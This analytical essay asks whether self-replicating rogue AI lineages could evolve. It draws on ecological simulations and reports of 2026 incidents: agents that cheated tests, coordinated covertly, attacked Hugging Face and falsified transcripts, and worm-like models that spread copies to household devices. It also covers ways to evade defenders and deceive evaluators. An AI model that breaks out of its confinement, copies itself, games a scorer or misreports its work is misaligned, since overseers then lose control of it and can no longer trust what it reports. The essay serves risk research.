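Recent simulations replace short programs with agents that move around a virtual world. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes populations of more than 60,000 agents, each controlled by a small neural network. The agents receive no training or reward for any particular behaviour, and parents pass on their networks with random changes. To survive and reproduce, agents must collect water, energy and "biomass", the material from which the simulation makes new agents.

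In one set of worlds, one side was water and the other was dry land. Early agents that wandered ashore often failed to find their way back and died. Their biomass piled up on land as food, while the population in the water shrank. This created a rich niche for any agent that could go ashore and return.

Bejjani and colleagues ran four populations with a built-in compass and four without in each of five world sizes. They counted the niche as exploited once the biomass on land had fallen by at least 10% from its peak. This happened in 17 of the 20 populations with a compass but only one of the 20 without, so a large unused resource did little for lineages that couldn't reach it. Most of the populations without a compass died out.

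In a further 192 runs, populations in worlds 512 cells wide discovered the trips about six times as fast as those in worlds 128 cells wide, and went extinct at about a twenty-fifth of the rate. Larger populations can better survive early accidents, and they produce more mutants, as in Rainey and Travisano's larger tubes.

Populations evolved new behaviour early and then changed little. In all 17 successful populations with a compass, the decline in biomass on land began within the first 145,000 steps of runs planned to last two million. In the example described most fully, agents had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population then stayed largely stable to the end. In some larger worlds, biomass built up again and groups of agents resumed the trips, but this was a return to earlier behaviour. Other experiments produced agents that used vision to find food and attack one another.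 The researchers did not measure whether fitness kept rising, so slow improvement may have continued after the visible changes stopped.

The agents had no memory and only 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable values in their networks, which may have limited what they could evolve. John (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* that the team is building larger worlds spread across several processors. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, hopes to see behaviour like that of octopuses or birds, but does not yet know what conditions it would require.

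Other projects are testing whether novelty can continue for longer. *Genesis* (2026) introduces a platform for studying evolution without a function that scores the organisms, and states that nobody had previously tested the effect of removing that function completely. Tierra is at least a partial precedent, since Ray's programs also evolved without a score. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) are language models that can invent new practices and record them in written artifacts, so they do not depend on random changes to a network.

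*TerraLingua* also points out a difficulty in measuring open-ended evolution, the continuing production of new and more complex forms. Researchers usually have to decide in advance what to count, but a truly new behaviour may fall outside those categories. Bejjani and colleagues measured foraging, movement, attacks and population size, and watched the simulations for other patterns. They could have missed a new way of life that left those measures unchanged and looked unremarkable on screen.

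## What has been observed of AI systems that copy themselves or act outside control

The programs in Tierra and Avida ran in worlds that researchers had built and could restart. A rogue AI lineage would have to find computers, run copies of itself on them and keep those copies going while people tried to shut them down. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems did some of these things in tests, and a few did so in real incidents. News reports tend to use "rogue AI" for four different things. An AI system can enter someone else's system without permission (break-in) or leave the environment its developer meant to confine it to (breakout). It can keep running for a long time without its developer's support (persistence). A population of copies can also evolve, which requires inherited differences that affect how fast the copies multiply.

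Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, makes similar distinctions. He wrote in October 2026 that break-ins and breakouts had already happened, but that full escape and the infiltration of organisations from the inside were still hypothetical. Even a fully escaped system could run for years without evolving if it made no copies or only identical ones.

### Agents that left their test

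The best-documented incident began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on hacking exercises. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents given these looked for a way to cheat. While looking, they found signs of one another and set up a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

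These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in total. They had the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data lacked a small part of the activity, and the agents under investigation had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published report. METR's counts are therefore approximate, but there is no serious doubt that the agents broke out of their test and broke into another company.

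The incident is much weaker evidence of persistence. The agents were still runs that OpenAI had launched, and activity on the board fell sharply after many of those runs ended on 12 July. METR could not find out why so many stopped at once. The group grew because more agents found the board, especially after OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, not because the agents reproduced. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

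Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) lists other cases from the same months. OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and some attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious programs. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major incidents by early September and says the word "rogue" misleadingly attributes human qualities to software.

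In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, date the first breakouts within OpenAI to May. They repeat a description of several secret AI "civilizations" that started, were wiped out and started again over the summer. If later groups inherited something from earlier ones, this would be a step towards a lineage. But similar groups could also form independently whenever OpenAI put similar models in similar conditions. Biologists needed genetic evidence to settle the same question about the S ecotype in the LTEE. METR's investigation covered only the July episode.

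### Copying on instruction

In tests of self-copying, researchers usually tell the AI to copy itself, so the results don't show whether it would do so unprompted. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits the job into parts such as obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. None of the seven leading models it tested could do every part. They were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but had trouble installing copies on new machines and keeping access to them. The institute added that a model could pass every part separately and still fail to combine them.

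Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in March 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested had copied themselves without human help. Each system was a language model with software that let it run commands. Copying can be an easy task, however. In an earlier study from the same university, it mostly involved copying a running model to another file system, which took about 30 steps of fairly ordinary programming. The researchers also made few attempts in that study.

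Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested whether AI models could get into another computer and set up a working copy of themselves there. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that by May 2026 the success rate had risen from 6% to 81% within a year. One outside commentator described the result as "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself). In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects a company network with even moderate monitoring to be much harder to get into.

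A high success rate in such a test is weak evidence of persistence, since someone could notice and remove a working copy the day after the test ends. For a population to survive, each copy must on average produce at least one lasting successor before it is lost. A model that installs a copy in 81% of attempts will die out if it gets only one attempt before its owner shuts it down. With two attempts, it would leave 1.62 copies on average, and the population would grow. Palisade's figure measures only the copying step, and the number of attempts a copy would get on the real internet is unknown.

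### A small model on cheap television boxes

In the most recent large study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models, which anyone can download, could spread among cheap household devices. Both work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In one experiment, researchers connected 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, to run Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held a small part. The researchers installed the model themselves. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). At that speed, setting up the software on one new device would take between 71 and 150 hours, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese article *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026).

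In a second experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine unfamiliar types of machine. Ordinary malicious software often fails on a device its author did not plan for, but a model can read the error messages and try something else.

In the third experiment, the researchers built an isolated network of eight simulated Android devices and started a worm on one of them. The worm had to reach the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence.

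According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), GLM-5.2 spread a different model with 8 billion parameters, not itself, and models of that size still have trouble with the whole chain. If the smaller models cannot repeat what GLM-5.2 did for them, any further spread depends on GLM-5.2. They would then not form an evolving lineage, because that requires offspring that can reproduce.

The researchers had also left the devices accessible without a password. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objects that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs and explicitly instructed them to spread. He concludes that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Zhou and Freeman accept part of this. They treat their results as an upper limit and say, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator"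 (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

They do expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if past rates of improvement continue. The forecast extends a trend in a general index of model ability, on which small open models have gained about 13.7 points a year. The index is a reasonable guide to how capable a small model will be, but it does not measure how often one would succeed against real, protected devices.

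### Large servers, small devices and borrowed models

These studies suggest three kinds of habitat, which demand different things of a lineage.

The largest models need data centres. Nolan mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some of them. They run on expensive machines, which the owners can monitor and switch off. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran in this kind of data centre, at the developer's expense. An unauthorised group of agents might also hide there for a time. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview about a METR report of May 2026, says the report found that models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside the companies that built them. This is a judgement about what models could do, based on evidence from four developers, rather than an observation of a deployment that lasted.

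Small models could use home devices that nobody looks after and that no central switch can turn off. According to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), the models that can complete the chain are currently too big for these devices, and the models that fit are not good enough. The gap is wider for a model limited to a single cheap computer. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that runs his house lights and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's trial proves little, but it suggests that a model can run on a device without being able to act competently there.

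The habitat is also poor in computing power. 虎嗅网 estimates that two million such devices have about as much combined computing power as 40 H100s, the chips that data centres use for AI. In groups of 15, the devices could hold about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but every copy would run very slowly.

A third proposed kind of replicator has no model of its own. It is a set of prompts, notes and other files that makes a model behave as a particular agent and arranges for further copies of those files to run. Some writers on AI safety call it a personality self-replicator. The model belongs to someone else, usually a company that charges for access. The files are tiny compared with a model, so they would be easy to copy and edit, and every edit could pass to the next copy. Such an agent would depend on someone else's model, much as a parasite in Tierra depends on another program's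 code. A company that recognised the agent could cut off its access, but the agent might then move to another provider or to an open model. In early 2026, open models were too weak at long tasks to be an attractive option.

Personality self-replicators remain a proposal. One writer who had expected such agents to get out of hand within weeks or months later decided that they had not been autonomous enough. The July incident included something that resembles inheritance between personalities. The agent that started the main message board passed a dossier of its research to a newcomer working on the same exercise. The newcomer took a version of its name, became its designated successor and later directed much of the group's work. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to the successor. But the first agent had not created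 the successor, and the many agents that took orders from the successor did not become copies of it.

### No record of evolution over generations

None of these tests and incident reports describes a self-sustaining population of AI copies in which anyone measured heredity, selection and fitness over generations. The Hugging Face investigators recorded what agents did and whom they communicated with. The Anthropic researchers counted the devices a worm reached. To show evolution, researchers would need to know which copy came from which, how the copies differed, whether a difference passed to later copies, and whether copies with it multiplied faster than copies without it.

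One result from the Anthropic study comes fairly close to showing heredity. When small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The later copies inherited something useful and did better because of it. This could happen without selection, however, much as a laboratory notebook becomes more useful as students pass it on. If every copy left exactly one successor and each added a line to the notes, performance would improve even though no variant outcompeted another.

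The notes might still affect fitness in a population that was free to grow. Suppose that each copy survives and tries to set up one new copy per round. A lineage that succeeds 45% of the time grows by a factor of 1.45 each round, and one that succeeds 84% of the time grows by a factor of 1.84. After ten rounds, a single founder would have grown to about 41 copies in the first lineage and about 445 in the second. The second lineage's relative fitness, measured as in the LTEE by the ratio of growth rates, would be 1.64 (ln 1.84 / ln 1.45). But if the lineages spent most of their time looking for devices they could enter, installing copies more reliably would make much less difference. The study did not measure this kind of growth, so the rise from 45% to 84% cannot be read as a fitness curve.

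Such a population could exist without having been recorded. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that agents had been getting loose within OpenAI since May, and that the company gave no account, even a partial one, until the end of July. A lineage on neglected home devices might take longer to find than agents on a developer's own servers. Still, a population would need time to leave evidence of evolution. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator to double within days. At four days per doubling, a single copy would need about 17 doublings, or ten weeks, to fill the two million boxes. After that, new copies could only replace lost ones. If they did so at the same pace, the lineage would go through about 90 generations in a year, roughly as many as the bacteria in an LTEE flask go through in two weeks.

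## Would new hosting, financial or social niches restart improvement in rogue AI lineages?

Nobody has observed an evolving population of rogue AIs, so the case that new niches would restart improvement in one rests on analogy. Copies of an AI agent differ in their instructions, tools, notes or underlying model, and a copy that makes further copies passes on some of these differences. A difference that helps on a cheap household device may be useless on a rented server, so a copy's success depends on its niche. Some niches are unused or poorly used, and a lineage that has almost stopped improving can enter one. It performs badly there at first, so it again has room for large improvements.

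Researchers have argued at length about whether AI systems vary, inherit differences and succeed at different rates, the usual conditions for natural selection. They have paid less attention to whether unused niches exist and what a newcomer could still improve there. New niches could restart improvement only in a lineage that had slowed down, and a lineage that kept adopting better models as developers released them might not slow down.

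### Who thinks AI will evolve, and who doubts it

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Agents will differ in their goals and planning ability, later agents will resemble earlier ones, whether they arise by copying, redesign or imitation, and some designs will spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects that an AI could adapt in hours as much as living things do in hundreds of thousands of years. The argument mainly concerns competition among companies and armies that use AI, not escaped agents. Its closest link to niches is the claim that variation lets agents specialise and that groups of specialists can be fitter than uniform groups. This claim concerns how well such groups perform, not whether their improvement speeds up.

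In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that a process can meet these minimal conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian. AI development so far resembles dog breeding, because people decide which systems to copy. Breeders can select for obedience as easily as for aggression. Designers also borrow improvements from unrelated systems and replace whole designs at once, which weakens natural selection.

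Rogue lineages have by definition left the breeders' control, so that part of the reply doesn't cover them. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be dangerous if they copied themselves unsupervised and competed for computing time and money. But they doubt that even these "feral" AIs would evolve blindly, because intelligent agents could plan their own changes.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* draws a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The paper asks under what ecological conditions AI becomes able to evolve, so it addresses how evolution starts rather than whether it restarts. Their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026) says that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but makes the ecosystem scenario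 possible.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry expects feral AIs to appear at some point, through accident or malice, and to be very hard to eradicate. But they would have to compete with benign AIs that remain under human control. This is close to an argument about occupied niches, though Boudry doesn't put it that way.

One essay presents most of the niche argument through a story, offered as an illustration rather than a prediction. An agent does small programming jobs, earns more than it spends on running costs and makes copies, each with notes on what its parent learned. Six months later, thousands of descendants compete for the same jobs and profits have almost vanished. Some lineages die out, while others start selling their own software, cheating clients or providing services to other agents. After this move, the story mainly describes a rise in the number of copies. The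 claim that the copies would also improve faster is an inference from the biology, as is most of what can be said about particular niches.

### Three needs that every copy has

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes AI lineages as competing for computing resources, capital and attention, which correspond to the hosting, financial and social niches. A cell can live on either glucose or acetate, but an AI copy needs somewhere to run, a way to pay for it or avoid paying, and often people who help it. A niche for a rogue lineage is therefore a combination of these, such as rented servers paid for with freelance work.

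Changing only one part of the combination may do little. If a shortage of computers limits a lineage's growth, a better way of attracting followers will not help unless those followers supply computers or the money to rent them. But copies that earn money can pay for copies that do not, wherever they run. L releases acetate that S eats, but it cannot send that food to a colony of S somewhere else.

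### Hosting

Most places where an AI could run are already in use. Paying customers compete for rented servers, and companies run their own work in their data centres. Neglected household devices have more spare capacity, though malicious software already uses some of them. A wrinkly mat excludes newcomers, but a resident program may not, because two programs can share a machine if it has enough memory. However, a conspicuous program might alert the owner, who would then remove both.

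Hosting also has the clearest trade-off of the three niches, between a model's competence and its ability to fit on cheap devices. A lineage can't escape this trade-off by changing strategy, so the trade-off could keep a lineage of small models on household devices separate from a lineage of large models in data centres. The trade-off could weaken as small models improve.

Of the hosting niches, the small devices would in principle give a lineage the most to learn, because it would have to cope with many kinds of hardware, machines that disappear without warning and very slow computation. But these conditions may also leave it least able to improve. Even one round of trial and error would take a long time on devices as slow as Zhou and Freeman's television boxes, and retraining a model takes far more computing power than running it.

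A lineage that moved between rented servers owned by different companies would have plenty of computing power, but the machines would be similar and most of its skills would carry over. It would gain room to grow and some protection against being shut down by one owner, but few new improvements.

### Earning money

Firms, freelancers and ordinary AI services already do most of the legal paid work an AI agent could do. They have bank accounts and reputations, and their customers have somewhere to complain. A rogue lineage would often use the same models as its competitors, so it would have no advantage in skill, and it would have to hide what it was. In the essay's story, the first agent is paid $40 for a job that costs it $30. If a rival charged $29, the agent could not match that price without losing money. Criminals already fill many of the illegal niches, and banks and police already look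 for these criminals.

New kinds of work appear as the economy changes, and nobody is established in them at first. A lineage might enter early, since its copies can work around the clock and try many ideas at once. But ordinary AI services can do the same, with more money and without having to hide. A lineage that arrives after them could be shut out, just as *P. fluorescens* cells that reached the surface a few hours late were excluded by the cells already there, even though they could have lived there.

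Some rogue AI lineages could specialise in honest work and others in fraud. Honest work pays better under a stable identity with a long record of satisfied customers, while an identity used for fraud is soon exposed and becomes useless. Fraud is also likely to pay best when it is rare, because victims, banks and platforms learn to recognise common methods. Honest work has a milder version of this effect, because each additional seller pushes prices down. Both effects resemble negative frequency dependence. But one lineage could do both kinds of work under separate identities, so the trade-off would produce specialised identities more than specialised lineages.

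An agent that has never earned money would have to learn to judge which jobs it can finish, deal with customers and control its costs, and learning these skills would bring it large gains. Most of them apply to many kinds of work, so a second or third way of earning would probably bring a smaller burst of improvement than the first.

### Helpers, customers and followers

People can give an AI lineage money, computers, legal protection or attention. Ordinary AI systems already occupy much of this niche. Paul Rainey, of the *Pseudomonas* experiments, and his colleague Hochberg argue that AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education, according to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. They add that people who rely on AI for memory and decisions may find it hard to do without. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary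 Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes their more speculative idea that humans and AI could come to function as a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they merged into the first complex cells. A person who already depends on one AI system has less need of another, so an established service could keep a rogue newcomer out.

Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution shows how AI systems might keep human support. In the model, AI systems that share weights (the numbers that make up a model) and infrastructure can all fail together, and people can then restore some of them. If people mostly restore the systems that helped them, natural selection can favour helping, even though it uses resources that a system could have used to copy itself. This requires people to identify the helpful systems accurately enough. Below a certain accuracy, selfish systems get restored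 so often that selection never favours helping. Human support is also limited, so each AI receives less of it as the AIs multiply. This limits their numbers, but it would keep different types alive only if they relied on different people or different kinds of support.

For a rogue lineage, the most likely trade-off is between being known and being hard to find. Followers need a name they recognise, but that name also helps people who are trying to shut the lineage down. A lineage that hides well loses most of its support from followers. Visible and hidden specialists might therefore both persist, unless one lineage combined an attractive public front with well-hidden copies elsewhere.

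Lineages may have more left to learn in the social niche than in the others, because people get bored, grow suspicious and warn one another. A method that worked last year may therefore fail now. A lineage could keep changing indefinitely without becoming better at winning support than its ancestors were in their own time. Mahadevan and Fisher's models produced this kind of turnover.

### What planning would change

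The greatest difference between bacteria and AI lineages is that an AI could try to work out what a new niche requires. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calculates how much this might speed up adaptation after the environment changes.

In the model, every member of a lineage chooses one of two actions in each generation, and only one of the actions succeeds. Members that chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share *p* of its members choose it, because it then always has some survivors. When a different share, *f*, choose it, the lineage loses some growth in each generation:

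loss = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]

Lo and Zhao start with a population in which nearly all members are adapted to *p* = 0.4, then change *p* to 0.6. The loss for the old behaviour is 0.081, so the lineage grows about 8% less per generation than a well-adapted one. They then compare three ways of recovering.

| How the population adapts | Average generations needed to remove 99% of the loss |
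|---|---|
| Natural selection alone, with one member in 10,000 already adapted | 145 |
| Selection, plus inherited learning that closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation | 22 |
| Selection and learning, plus one trial variant per generation that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |

If a generation lasted four days, as in the earlier estimate for household devices, a lineage relying on selection alone would need about 19 months, and the planning lineage would need less than four weeks. Improvement could therefore restart much more sharply in a rogue lineage that entered a new niche than in any bacterium.

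The burst of improvement would be faster but no larger, because all three populations recover the same lost growth. Improvement then ends because the best behaviour stays the same. A lineage that uses up a niche's improvements in weeks would need new niches far more often than bacteria do to keep improving at that pace. Trying more variants per generation speeds recovery only up to a limit. If no variant can close more than half of the gap, even trying an unlimited number per generation makes long-run recovery slightly less than twice as fast as trying one.

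These figures also depend on the favourable assumptions that every variant moves in the right direction and that a reliable evaluator picks the best. Lo and Zhao show that if the evaluator has the wrong target, the lineage converges on the wrong behaviour, and more search only gets it there sooner. A lineage in an unfamiliar niche would be especially likely to choose the wrong target. For example, if it judged its methods by the money they earned in a week, it might settle on ones that got its copies shut down within a month.

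Planning might also help a lineage reach niches that blind evolution rarely enters. In Ara−3, the first step towards using citrate was harmful for thousands of generations, so selection would have removed any cell that took it. A planning lineage could accept a temporary loss. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs whose designs can differ greatly from their parents', and finds that a design's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does, not only on its immediate fitness.

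Harris also finds that fitness need not rise at all in such a population. If fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself, fitness does rise to the highest reachable value. The population would then stay on a plateau, unlike the LTEE populations, whose fitness keeps rising. Further gains would require a change in what determines fitness, such as a new niche provides. The model fits rogue lineages only loosely, because humans in the model decide how much computing power each AI receives, and the AIs do not communicate.

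Real AI agents do communicate, so a lineage could copy a useful tool or set of notes from another lineage, or from the public internet, whereas an LTEE ecotype has to find its own improvements. Boudry and Friederich count such borrowing as a reason to call AI evolution less Darwinian, but it may make improvement faster. It could also make entering a new niche less important, because if lineages that stay behind can copy whatever is learned in the new niche, improvement will speed up in every niche or in none.

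### Why there might be little left to gain

The strongest reason to expect only a small restart is that many of the skills a lineage needs are general. A lineage needs most of the abilities that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested in RepliBench in any niche, and planning and writing software are useful almost everywhere. By contrast, S's skill at using acetate is of little use during rapid growth on glucose.

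If general skill has already brought the newcomer halfway to the best behaviour, *f* is 0.5 on arrival instead of 0.4, and the formula for lost growth gives a loss of 0.020 instead of 0.081. Halving the mismatch leaves the lineage with only about a quarter as much growth to regain. The same skills that let a lineage enter many niches would therefore shrink the burst of improvement in each, as the Casimir experiment suggested for bacteria with a broad niche.

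A capable generalist might also prevent specialists from persisting. A cell that is good at one task is often worse at another because both depend on the same limited supply of protein. A software agent can store separate instructions for each niche and load the set it needs with almost no overhead. A lineage of such agents could displace specialists in earning and persuasion, where most trade-offs concern identities rather than abilities. Hosting is the most likely exception, because instructions can't make a large model fit on a small device.

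If specialists did persist, splitting would slow the search for improvements in each niche. Suppose each copy has one chance in 100,000 per day of discovering a method. A lineage of 10,000 copies would find it in ten days on average. If the copies divided equally among five niches and only those in one niche could discover the method, those 2,000 copies would take 50 days. Sharing discoveries between niches would help only with methods that work in more than one. Howells and colleagues saw signs of this slowdown in *P. fluorescens*.

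The model itself may also limit improvement. A lineage can edit its notes and tools easily, but changing a model's weights takes data, skill and a lot of computing power. Notes from earlier copies helped the small models in Zhou and Freeman's study, but a model with fixed weights can benefit only from notes it can interpret and follow, so these gains should shrink as the best notes accumulate. Moving to another niche would make new notes useful without making the model more capable. If the lineage switched to a better model that a developer had released, it might improve greatly without changing niche, but its competitors and the people hunting it could adopt the same model.

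### When defenders close a niche

Unlike the wrinkly cells, which nobody tried to keep off the surface of the broth, a rogue AI lineage would face people who could close its accounts, repair the devices it used and warn those it dealt with. They could shut a niche before the lineage had time to adapt to it, then look for similar copies elsewhere.

Incomplete control may have the opposite effect. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, compare it to the widespread use of antibiotics, which favours resistant bacteria. If defenders remove nine copies in ten, the survivors will tend to be those that are harder to find or remove, and their descendants may inherit these traits. Boudry accepts the point but expects a long arms race without a permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and security software.

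An arms race would keep adaptation going without any new niche, but much of that adaptation might be specific to the current defences. In Avida, hosts evolved the ability to perform complex tasks to escape parasites, then lost it when researchers removed the parasites. A rogue lineage could likewise keep improving at avoiding detection without getting better at anything else, and it might lose this ability where nobody was looking for it.

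Large takedowns could also favour lineages that adapt quickly. In simulations of two-legged walkers, researchers periodically wiped out most of the population and let a few survivors refill the empty niches. These populations eventually occupied more niches than populations that evolved without extinctions, because the survivors that could adapt fastest had the most descendants. The niches in those simulations remained open after each extinction. If defenders also closed the niches a lineage had used, its survivors would have much less to expand into.

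### Survival, ability and danger

Moving into a second niche can help a lineage survive even if none of its copies improves. If defenders have a 10% chance of clearing any one niche in a given month, a lineage confined to one niche has a 10% chance of disappearing that month. A lineage in two niches has a 1% chance of losing both, provided the chances are independent. They may not be, because copies with the same weights can fail together, as Lo and Zhao point out. A discovery that helps defenders recognise the model in one place might expose it everywhere. Still, spreading out would usually make a lineage harder to eliminate.

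Higher fitness does not always mean greater ability. Tierra's parasites spread because they had lost the code for copying themselves and could therefore reproduce with less computation. A rogue lineage on household devices might likewise become fitter in that niche by evolving towards a smaller, simpler agent that needs little computation to copy itself but has less general capability.

Other niches would reward capability more directly. A lineage that supported itself through difficult paid work would earn more if it became better at a wide range of tasks. In a social niche, where human judgement determines who receives resources, selection could favour deception as well as usefulness. Harris shows that this will happen if deceiving human evaluators increases an AI's reproductive success beyond what its real usefulness would bring.

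The danger also depends on how many copies a lineage has. A million copies of a mediocre agent might do more harm than a hundred copies of one that was still improving, and they would be harder to remove. A lineage could therefore become more dangerous by spreading into new niches, even if adaptation did not restart. Adaptation could also restart and leave the lineage fairly harmless, for example if it only got better at running on old television boxes.

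### How to tell a restart from mere spread

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" for AI systems. It would examine the whole system around a model and use measurable thresholds, because the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is not enough for regulators to act on. Such an assessment could show that a population was able to evolve, but investigators would need a record of its fitness over time to show that a new niche had restarted its adaptation.

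The number of copies would be a poor measure of improvement. Suppose two lineages enter new niches. In the first, each copy leaves an average of 1.2 copies every week, so after ten weeks the lineage is 6.2 times its original size. In the second, each copy leaves an average of 1.05 copies in the first week, and this figure rises by 0.03 every week to reach 1.32 in the tenth. The second lineage grows only 5.3-fold over the same period, but it is the only one that is adapting. Its rise would count as a restart only if it was faster than the lineage's improvement just before the move.

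Investigators would therefore need to measure how fast each lineage improved before and after it entered the niche, and compare it with related lineages that did not enter it. If the related lineages improved equally fast at the same time, the likely cause would be a new model or a shared tool. If the lineages that entered did well from the first day and never got better, they had found a rich niche to which they were already suited.

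Researchers could use saved files to compare early copies of a rogue AI with their descendants, as the LTEE does with frozen samples. They could run both in an isolated test network, on the same tasks and with the same hardware and defences. If the early copies did just as well as their descendants under the new niche's conditions, the lineage had not adapted to it. If the descendants did better there but worse under the old conditions, their gains were specific to the new niche. A separate set of unrelated tasks would show whether the descendants had also become more capable in general.

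Researchers would have to hold the underlying model constant in some of these comparisons to separate what the lineage had learned from what a developer had supplied. They should also vary how common each type of copy is, since an agent may do well only while its methods are rare. Turnover would show up as descendants that beat current defences but fail against older ones that their ancestors could overcome.
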